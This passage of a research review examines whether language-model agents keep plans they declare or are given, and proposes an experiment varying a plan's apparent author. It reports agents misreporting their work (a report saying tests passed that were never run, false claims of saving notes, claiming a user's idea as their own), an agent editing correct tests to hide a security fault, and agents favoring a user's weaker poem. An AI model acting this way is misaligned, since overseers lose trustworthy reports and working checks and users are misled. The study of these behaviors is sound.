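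People's persistence scores averaged 3.17. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were fairly close, at 2.49 and 2.67, while GPT-5 persisted longer, at 4.55. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, scored −1.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, so the researchers could not calculate a score. Newer models may behave differently, and Molinaro and colleagues note that Gemini's resemblance to people could come from seeing the human data in training. But the scores vary too much to assume that a model will persist as people do.

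The likely causes of the human results also apply poorly to an agent reading its memory file. People remember goals better when they have written them, but the agent gets the exact text of the date-code line in both case A and case B, and doesn't remember writing it in either. Training a model to follow users' instructions might make it stick more firmly to a user's plan than to its own. But models also learn from human writing, in which people often defend their own ideas, so they could have picked up the human pattern.

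Experiments on models can avoid the main weakness of the experiment on personal goals, because a researcher can start two sessions from identical text and change only the name of its supposed author. A person who has written a goal cannot also read it as someone who didn't write it.

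## How far language-model agents follow declared and given plans

Most research on agents and their plans examines whether agents follow a plan, without varying its supposed author. The plan may be a *given plan*, which a user or developer supplies, or a *declared plan*, which the agent states before or during the task.

### Measuring compliance with a given plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. The tasks came from real bug reports. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all of which were well behind the best models of late 2026.

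SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases. The agent should navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests. Nothing in the software forces it to do so. The experiment used eight settings:

- the standard plan
- no plan
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with the project's existing tests added at the start and end
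- the plan with a summary of changes added
- the plan with patching moved ahead of reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

Liu and colleagues score each run on three measures between 0 and 1:

- *Phase compliance* is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- *Order compliance* is the largest number of phases that the agent first reached in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
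- *Phase fidelity* is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan does not mention.

The overall score is the cube root of their product:

compliance = (phase × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

In one short run, the agent read files for three steps, then patched the code and submitted the patch, which did not fix the bug. It carried out two of the plan's four phases, so phase compliance was 0.5. Those two came in the right order, so the order score was also 2/4 = 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity was 1. The overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 0.63.

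If the agent had also run the project's existing tests, which is usually good practice, fidelity would have fallen to 4/5 and the score to about 0.58, so better work can receive a lower score.

### Removing, spoiling and repeating the plan

A high score doesn't prove that the plan had any effect, because a model may have learned the same routine in training. The no-plan setting tests for this. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still mostly went through the four phases, though GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

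All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least closely. So a plan can help an agent that does not carry it out as written.

The plan sometimes hurt performance. Each model failed 11 to 34 tasks with the plan that it solved without it. Much of this was chance, but 4 to 16 such tasks per model remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for variation between repeated runs. In these cases the agent tried to reproduce the bug, as the plan required, but wrote a faulty test and then produced one patch after another that failed it.

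An incomplete plan generally did more harm than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out only the reproduction phase than when they had no plan. The incomplete plan seems to have displaced their useful habit of reproducing bugs, which is good evidence that these models were using the plan. DeepSeek-R1's steep decline is weaker evidence, because in 349 runs without the reproduction phase it produced badly formatted requests that the software could not carry out. Much of its trouble therefore had little to do with which plan it was following.

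Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, but it clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders kept agents from starting side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders.

This kind of wandering can become *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually comes to pursue something other than its assigned goal. An agent can change its plan without drifting, for example by finding a quicker way to move the date code. It has drifted if it starts tidying the layout of each file it opens and is still doing so two hours later. The reminder experiment is only indirect evidence of drift, because the compliance score records the kinds of action an agent takes and not what it is trying to achieve. An agent could carry out the navigation, reproduction, patching and validation steps while working on the wrong task.

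### Whether agents keep to plans they declare

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) write their own plans. Each model then received its plan as text and worked through the task one action at a time. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world), Mind2Web and WebArena (websites), and SWE-bench Verified (software repair).

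A checking program compared each plan with the agent's actions. It counted the plan as kept only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions between steps. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% |
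| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% |

Gemma kept its declared order least often, in 12.1% of software repairs, and DeepSeek most often, in 67.9% of WebArena tasks.

Agents follow longer plans less often partly because missing one step means failing to follow the whole plan. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step in its place, it would follow a five-step plan 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>) and a nine-step plan 13% of the time. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web (39%, 31% and 10% for the three lengths) roughly fit this pattern. Qwen's results on ALFWorld (37%, 10% and 1%) fall much faster, so something else must have made its longer plans harder to follow. Longer plans may go with harder tasks, and agents had only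 24 actions to finish.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the checking program agreed only modestly with two human judges (κ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The humans agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35. It is often unclear whether an agent has followed its plan. For example, an agent that plans to open the fridge and take out a tomato might see one on the counter and take that instead. It has skipped a step, but most people would say it acted sensibly.

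### What changes when software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built programs that managed the work so that the model could not ignore the plan. One followed a fixed list of steps. Another revised the remaining steps after each result. A third divided the task into subgoals and gave these to separate workers. The last, called search, tried several candidate plans, each from a fresh start, and had a model choose the most promising outcome. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld.

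| How the agent worked | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Declared plan, supplied as text | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Subgoals given to workers | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Search | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

The highest success rate, DeepSeek's 91.8%, came from search, which gets several attempts at each task. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues let agents without plans make three attempts and had the same judge choose among them. Search still beat them by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld, so extra attempts explain only part of its lead.

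Holding an agent to its original plan helped some models much more than others. The fixed plan greatly improved Gemma's results, but it added less than 8 points for DeepSeek and only 1 for Qwen. On WebArena it lowered DeepSeek's success from 47.2% to 37.2%. Most of the benefit for DeepSeek and Qwen, the two stronger models, came from ways of organizing the work that left room for revision or alternatives. In all of these systems, the software keeps the agent on course, much as a hook in Claude Code would, so their success is not evidence that the model has become more committed.

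### Plans, actions and reports in real sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects rather than on the short, artificial tasks used in benchmarks. They compared the agent's stated plan, the actions the software recorded, and the agent's final report by reducing each to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running a command.

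Their measure of divergence between a plan *P* and a log *L* is

divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |*P*| is the number of steps in the plan. Suppose an agent says it will read the date code, edit it and run the tests, but in fact reads it, runs the tests and then edits. Two of the three planned steps appear in the planned order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

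That is also the median for the 2,646 sessions from which the researchers could recover a plan. The mean was 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had stated. These figures could be too low, because a typical log had 59 actions and a planned "edit" matches an edit to any file, so an unrelated edit could count as following the plan. They could also be too high, because a language model extracted the plans, and about a fifth of the steps in a hand-checked sample were ones the agent had never stated.

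Developers were about as likely to later change or remove an agent's code whether or not the agent had departed from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). If most departures were lapses, corrections should be more common after them. Many departures were probably harmless, and some may have been improvements.

The final reports are more worrying because, when an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to match the plan more closely than the log of its actions. The reports also mentioned only about one action in eleven, though that is perhaps inevitable in a summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure the tilt towards the plan with an index, which is the share of the report's actions that match the plan in order minus the share that match the log. For example, if an agent edits the date code without running the tests but reports doing both, both reported actions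 match the plan and only one matches the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across sessions, the index rose with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55), partly because of how the two are defined. When the log contains the whole plan in order, anything a report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index cannot be above zero. The definitions do not require a positive index when the agent departs from the plan, but the index was usually positive in the sessions with the most divergence. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

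An agent's account of its work is therefore poor evidence of whether it kept to a plan. If the agent saves that account in a log, it may treat an abandoned step as finished when it reads the log in the next session.

### Promises and delayed tasks

A plan can also fail because the agent never stored it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. The study gave models 293 requests that invite such promises. With no tools available, four small open models either made an impossible promise or claimed to have already done the task in 45.9% of replies. The automatic checker flagged too many replies, but the rate was at least 31.5% even on the most cautious reading. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, though that model was also the judge.

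Giving the small models a tool for saving notes to memory did not fully solve the problem. With the tool, 10.4% of their replies still included a false claim that something had been saved. If an agent ends a session by promising to finish the date code first tomorrow but does not save that plan, the next session has no plan to follow or abandon.

A stored plan helps only if the agent acts on it at the right moment. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory, and *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) proposes handling it in software by separating maintaining an intention from deciding when to act. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this ability with a simulated week of 80 steps. While choosing everyday activities, the agent had to remember 81 tasks, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening or booking an appointment when a slot opened. Some tasks were later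 cancelled or moved.

The score, called F1, penalizes both missed tasks and actions taken at the wrong time. An agent that did 50 of the 81 tasks when they were due, and took 23 actions that were not due, would score about 65%. The best setup, which let the agent switch on regular prompts to check for news, scored 65.1%. Agents that kept their own to-do list scored 62.8% and had the fewest false alarms.

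The agents did worst on tasks whose cue they had to look for, for instance in their email. Even the setup that did best on these tasks completed only 15.8% of them. An agent can fail such a task even though its notes still contain the intention, because it never checked for the cue.

### Taking up a user's mistaken suggestion

Agents can also follow someone else's plan too readily. *XYEval* tested this by adding a wrong suggestion to tasks from six benchmarks. A model that had seen the correct solution usually wrote the suggestion, which began with "I think" and sounded confident. The original task stayed the same and the user didn't order the agent to follow the suggestion, so the agent was free to ignore it.

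Performance fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where the success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, a relative fall of 46.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 9.1% on the same benchmark. Adding a general warning to the instructions that users sometimes propose the wrong solution reduced Gemini's loss to 18.3%.

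When agents followed a bad suggestion, they had usually accepted it without examining it (53.5% of such cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.3% for GPT 5.5). In planning theory's terms, the agents adopted the user's plan with almost no deliberation, even though a suggestion leaves open whether to follow it.

Some agents also treated a user's suggestion as their own idea. In one software task, the user suggested changing a function called "stack", and the agent wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself." A model extracted statements about authorship from runs on SWE-bench Verified. The share of these statements that presented the suggested idea as the agent's own was more than twice as high in runs with the suggestion as in runs of the same tasks without it.

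That comparison matters because an agent might have thought of the same fix by itself. The increase means that the user's words led to more first-person claims, not that agents claimed the idea more often than they credited the user. "I think" may also partly express an agent's agreement with the suggestion. But "my gut feeling" is a claim about where the idea came from, and here it was probably false. The user's suggestion was in the task instructions, so the agents had better evidence of its source than the agent in case B, which finds an unsigned line in a file.

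### Why the rates cannot be compared

Comparing these figures does not show whether agents follow given plans better or worse than their own. The short repair run from earlier shows why. Its plan can be written as four actions: read the code, run a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and run the tests again. The agent only read and edited the code.

| Measure | Result for this run | Effect of one missed step |
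|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' compliance score | 0.63 | Lowers the score |
| Oota and colleagues' check | Plan not kept | Fails the whole plan |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's divergence | 0.5 | Raises divergence by one step's share |

The same run is therefore 63% compliant, a complete failure or half divergent, depending on the measure. The given plan in the repair study was a general routine that could suit almost any bug and that the models had probably seen in training. The declared plans were specific to one task, and the agents wrote them before they knew much about it. A specific plan is easier to break and more likely to need changing. The models, tasks and software also differed between studies. Isolating the effect of who wrote the plan requires experiments that keep the plan's text the same.

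### Telling revision from forgetting

All three measures also score a sensible change of plan the same as a lapse, although Bratman's norm of stability allows an agent to reconsider when something relevant has changed.

The agent might open the report page before finishing the date code. In one session, it has just discovered that the page contains the last use of the old library, so it cannot finish the date code without editing the page. In another, it has just read forty files of error messages and turns to the misspelled heading. The same departure from the plan appears in the log both times. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by rerunning each session with one change.

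| Change to the session | If the agent had revised its plan | If the agent had forgotten its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the discovery about the old library | It leaves the report page alone | It opens the page anyway |
| Repeat the plan just before the departure | It opens the page and can say why | It goes back to the date code |
| Remove the forty files of error messages | It opens the page anyway | It leaves the page alone |

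The second test needs care, because an obedient agent may treat a repeated plan as a new order and give up a good revision. For the same reason, the success of reminders in the repair study doesn't prove that the agents had been forgetting their plans.

Asking the agent why it departed from the plan is less reliable, because agents' reports tend to be biased towards the plan. An agent's silence also doesn't prove that it forgot. When Gemini models recognized a problem in their private reasoning during *XYEval*'s customer-service tasks, they failed to mention it to the user in 23% to 34% of cases.

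Forgetting and revision don't explain every departure from a plan. When Devstral-small was given a plan to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it usually reproduced the bug first, probably out of a habit from training. It did so near the start of the run, when it had had little time to forget the plan and nothing had happened to justify changing it. GPT-5 mini's departures look more like revision, since it tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones.

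An agent can also fail by keeping to a plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) set fifty tasks, ten of which had no solution. Models recognized that a task was unsolvable in under 10% of attempts, although they almost never gave up on solvable ones. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was old, and newer ones may do better. An agent that works on an impossible task until its time runs out has missed that the task is impossible, the one discovery that, on Bratman's theory, would require it to reconsider.

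An agent may not have the authority to revise a plan, even when it has a good reason to. In case B, finding the last use of the old library on the report page is a good reason to ask the user.

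## Experiments that change only the apparent author

To test whether authorship itself matters, a researcher could put the same plan in every agent's memory, tell half the agents that they wrote it and the other half that the user did, and keep everything else the same. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. But researchers have changed the apparent author of other things, such as a moral judgment, a wrong sum or an answer to a quiz question.

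### A moral judgment with three labels

Wang and Koch (2026) ran the closest test in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model first rated the options on a scale from 1 to 7. A new prompt then mentioned a rating the model had not favored and presented it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. Wang and Koch counted the model as adopting this planted rating if it now assigned a higher probability to it than to its original rating.

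| Model | Labeled as the model's own | Labeled as the user's | Labeled as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

All the labels were false, so the first column resembles case C, in which the software presents the user's line as the agent's own. These models readily accepted a judgment they had never made.

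The effect was much smaller in the other five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen-3.7-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Phi-4). They adopted a rating presented as their own previous answer in only 12% to 42% of trials, and the gap between their own label and another AI's was 5 to 27 percentage points. Wang and Koch describe these five as newer, but DeepSeek-V3.2 came out about a year after Phi-4, so age can't fully explain the difference.

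The wording of the label mattered too. In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the planted rating 81% of the time when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was". The rate fell to 13% without the word "your" and to 24% without "Note that". For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough by itself.

Wang and Koch also tested whether the models would keep the planted rating, by repeating it under the same label in another prompt and adding an argument for the model's original rating. When GPT-4o had adopted the planted rating, it kept that rating about 24% of the time, whichever author the label named. They conclude that the source affects whether a model adopts a judgment but not whether it keeps it.

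That conclusion would matter for plans, since Bratman's norm of stability is about keeping them. But the comparison leaves out every trial in which the model initially rejected the planted rating, and the label strongly affected which trials those were. GPT-4o accepted only 17% of the ratings labeled as another AI's, probably the ones it found most plausible. It accepted 91% of those labeled as its own, which must have included many it found less plausible. With groups this different, the label could affect persistence even though the rates are equal. Counting all trials, GPT-4o accepted and kept about 22% of the ratings labeled as its own (0.91 × 0.24) and 4% of those labeled as another AI's (0.17 × 0.24).

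### A decision with money behind it

An investment, unlike a rating, commits the model to a course of action. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini play a financial executive. In half the runs, the model chose which of two company divisions would receive $10 million. In the others, a predecessor had made the choice. The model then learned how the division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

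After bad results, o4-mini gave an average of $4.65 million to the division it had chosen itself and $5.18 million to one a predecessor had chosen. After good results, authorship made no significant difference. In the original version of this experiment, by contrast, people were most likely to put more money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

However, the comparison changed more than the author. When the first choice was its own, the model also read that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. This warning might have made it quicker to cut its losses.

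In another part of the study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of the money. But the executive also had stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay, so authorship was only one of several reasons to favor the division.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to an agent's ordinary work. It gave agents prewritten records of searches that had hit a dead end and measured how often the agents switched strategy. It detected no effect of the records' apparent author in any model. The records described work already done, though, and an agent can give up a fruitless search without giving up a plan for what to do next.

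### The same error in two roles

Other experiments leave out the label and change the conversational role. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, the text might say that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the "blind spot" as

blind spot = 1 − *A*<sub>own</sub> / *A*<sub>user</sub>

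where *A*<sub>own</sub> is the model's accuracy when the error is in its own turn and *A*<sub>user</sub> its accuracy when the error is in the user's. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's turn and 28% of those in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. A model that recovers from 20% and 7% also has a blind spot of 65%, so the measure gives the relative size of the gap and not how often the model fails.

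The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to mistakes in multi-step math problems. The models could fix many of these errors when the user appeared to have made them, so they did not simply lack the knowledge.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several datasets of model answers used for training, the typical example contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while these words are very common in datasets that come from reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

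Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. The leading models of late 2026 reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is probably a poor guide to them. The figure also depends on planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, because they may have missed some that they were able to catch.

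Tsui warns that the experiment varies conversational role, not authorship. A model continuing its own reply is mid-turn, while a model answering the user starts a new turn, so the error's position changes along with its role. Position may matter more. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that a model's leniency towards an action depends much more on where the action appears in the conversation than on an explicit statement of who wrote it.

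Still, models do represent the role internally. In two small models, Tsui found that the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) differed consistently between an error in the model's turn and the same error in the user's. Shifting the activations towards the user-turn pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns. The word "Wait" barely shifted the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

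The agent receives the date-code line in a tool's output in both case A and case B, so the message role cannot distinguish them, though it could distinguish a plan the agent has just stated in its own turn from the same plan pasted in by the user.

### An answer that stays in view

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether a model sticks to an answer more firmly when it can see that the answer was its own. Most of the trials used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, contradicted it or was blank. Gemma then gave a final answer. It could see its first answer in half the trials, and in the other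 half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after contrary advice. Gemma changed its answer after such advice 39.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 85.0% of the time when it was hidden.

Gemma might have been copying the visible answer without processing the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but its own answer in only 8.8%. It was therefore using the question, although it left a plainly wrong answer in place about a quarter of the time. Copying might be more likely when the model is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

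Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because text in the prompt outweighs what a model learned in training. They used invented cities, whose latitudes all appeared in the prompt. The gap remained, and the answer changed in 17.2% of trials when it was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

In the most relevant follow-up, the prompt credited the first answer to another model of similar size instead of Gemma. Gemma's final answer differed from the first in 33.2% of trials when the first was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Seeing the first answer no longer made a significant difference. This is fairly strong evidence that Gemma had favored the visible answer because it took that answer to be its own.

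Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to contrary advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule requires. A reaction of that size here would take its confidence down to about 37%, and it would switch. Even with the answer visible, and after allowing for the boost this gave, Gemma reacted twice as strongly as it should have. A model can therefore cling to its own answer and still give it up too easily when someone disagrees.

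GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible to them. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) reports ways of reducing a related bias in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which are hardly newer. Wang and Koch's results are the best available hint about later models, and suggest that the phrase "your previous answer" influences many of them less, though it still has some effect.

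### Disowning a word

An agent might also recognize its own words without any label. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, Lindsey asked a Claude model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, then inserted the unrelated word "bread" as the model's reply. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident.

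In other trials, Lindsey added the model's internal representation of "bread" to its activations at a point before the word appeared. The model then more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. The text was the same in both kinds of trial, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal states. This is consistent with the argument that identical inputs produce identical behavior, because Lindsey also altered the processing.

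A simpler explanation is that the added representation made "bread" seem to fit the sentence, and that the model accepts words that fit. Either way, the method gives an agent little help with its memory file. The activations from the session that wrote the date-code line are gone by the time another session reads it. The agent can consider whether the line sounds like something it would write, but a user's line with the same wording would sound the same.

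### Text that sways a model without settling anything

Stored text can strongly affect an agent without working as an intention. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents write notes during harmless sessions and then loaded the notes into new sessions with different tasks. In one experiment, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. The agents later judged pairs of poems, one of which the user claimed to have written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem, the weaker of the two, in 55% of pairs with such a note and in 21% with no memory. The note affected the agent's judgment without the agent having decided to favor weak poems, much as a friend's bad news might make a person gentler for the rest of the day.

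Another of their experiments is harder to classify. Agents repaired outdated software tests and often noted a procedure, such as updating the test whenever it disagreed with the program. Later they encountered correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave strangers an administrator's rights. Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82% of runs with its notes and 3% without memory. Such a note resembles a general policy, which in Bratman's theory is a kind of intention. But an agent that was only imitating a familiar routine would have done the same, and the experiment did not test whether the agents would keep following the procedure when they had a reason to drop it.

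Authorship also explains little of this result. When Sonnet 5 received a transcript of the earlier sessions instead of its notes, it hid the fault in only 1% of runs. The transcript recorded the same repairs by the same agent, so the difference came from how the notes described them. Liang and colleagues' software delivered every note under a heading that began "Your memory". Giving half the agents the same notes under "The user's notes" would have tested the effect of apparent authorship.

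A record can also serve only as evidence. In Bronder's experiments with false codes, Claude Opus 5 adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when an ordinary record contained it, and in 15 of 24 when the record was marked as unchecked. In a separate run, where the model could look up the right code with a reliable tool, it did so in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false one. That run differed in other ways too, but the result is what we would expect if the model had relied on the record only because it had no better source. By contrast, someone who intends to take the 9:40 train does not drop that plan just because a timetable shows another at 10:10.

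### Why leniency is not commitment

An answer about a city's latitude is true or false whatever anyone does next. It gives the model no further steps to take and rules out no options, so the results on errors and visible answers are poor evidence that models commit themselves to what they have said. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that originally supported it. A model that trusts its earlier answer in this way treats it as evidence of what is true, which is how Hedden thinks a traveller should treat an old note about a train.

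Overlooking an error also differs from refusing to reconsider. Adding "Wait" to the model's turn made many models check their work, even though it gave them no new information about the sum. If they had been holding to a decision in Bratman's sense, they would have needed some sign that circumstances had changed to reconsider it.

Leniency and commitment can also occur separately in one person. A programmer may overrate the code they wrote yesterday and have no plans to use it. They may also think badly of the order of work they chose and still follow it, like the woman in O'Brien's example who feels bound to stop at the cash machine. Likewise, an agent might rate its own plan generously and still drop it at the first distraction.

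### A direct test

A direct test would vary a stored plan's true author and its label independently. Some agents would receive their own plan under a label such as "Plan you wrote last session", and others would receive their own plan under "Plan the user wrote last session". The user's plan would appear under the same two labels. Each version would be on the same line of the same file.

If agents and users choose from the same list of ready-made plans, the true author can vary while the wording stays the same. In one run, an agent might read the program and choose "Finish moving the date code to the new library before touching the report page". In another, a user who has read the same program might make the same choice. If the label and surroundings are also the same, the true author should make no difference on average, unless the agent can find some trace of it. A second version of the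 experiment could let agents and users write plans in their own words, to test whether agents recognize their own style.

Because "your" had such a strong effect in Wang and Koch's experiment, some agents should see the label "Plan the assistant wrote last session" instead of "Plan you wrote". Users have the authority to give orders and may know things that the agent does not. A third label could therefore attribute the plan to another agent without that authority, and every label could add that the writer had read the whole program. If agents keep to their own plans more firmly than to this other agent's, neither obedience nor a belief that the writer knew more would easily explain the difference.

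An agent might also do the date code first without any plan. *The Default Trap* (2026) controls for this by comparing two plans that differ only in which of two things comes first, and by adding runs with no plan. For example, its plan for choosing a hotel puts either ratings or prices first. Here the second plan would put the report page first. Adding a plan also lengthens the input and moves the text after it (*Plans Fade Fast*, 2026), so some agents should receive unrelated text of the same length, or the words of the plan in a jumbled order.

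The second session would then give the agent a chance to show each of the roles that a plan can play.

| What to measure | What happens in the session | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Finding means | One use of the old library is in a script that the agent has no other reason to open | Whether the agent looks for remaining uses before it calls the work finished |
| Filtering options | The agent comes across the misspelled heading | Whether it leaves the heading alone, and whether it debates fixing it |
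| Resistance | The agent learns that starting with the report page would save 1, 5, 20 or 60 minutes | The saving at which half the agents switch |
| Authority to cancel | The reason given for the order of work disappears | Whether the agent changes the order itself, asks the user or carries on |

The third measure adapts the *indifference point* from Molinaro and colleagues' fishing game. This is the value of switching at which a player is equally likely to persist or switch. It is more informative than a single yes-or-no trial because almost every agent may keep the plan when switching saves only a minute and drop it when switching saves an hour, so a difference between the labels could show up only at savings in between.

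The fourth measure separates firmness from obedience, since an agent might keep a plan labeled as the user's only because it thinks it lacks permission to change it. If agents were less willing to change a plan for small savings when it was labeled as their own, but changed it without asking once its purpose was gone, their behavior would be hard to explain unless they were treating the plan as their own intention. If they kept the user's plan longer and asked before changing it, they would more likely be following an instruction. Researchers could also sort the agents' remarks about whose idea the plan was, as in *XYEval*. If the label changed only those remarks, it would have affected attribution but not how agents acted on the plan.

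Suppose that each combination of author and label has 200 runs, and that reversing the order of work would save 20 minutes. Agents that wrote the plan drop it in 30% of runs when the label says it is theirs and in 42% when the label says it is the user's. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200) ≈ 0.048

The gap of 12 percentage points is therefore about 2.5 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 21 points, so the effect could still be small or large. If the rates were the same for plans the user really wrote, the researchers could combine the two groups, because the wording is identical. With 400 runs for each label, the gap would be about 3.6 standard errors.

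This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they would not be if they all used the same few programs. Liang and colleagues make the same point about their 600 runs for each model, which relied on only six notes. The researchers should use many programs, run each one under every label, and compare the labels within each program. Otherwise, a few programs on which agents tend to drop any plan could end up mostly under one label and produce the whole gap.
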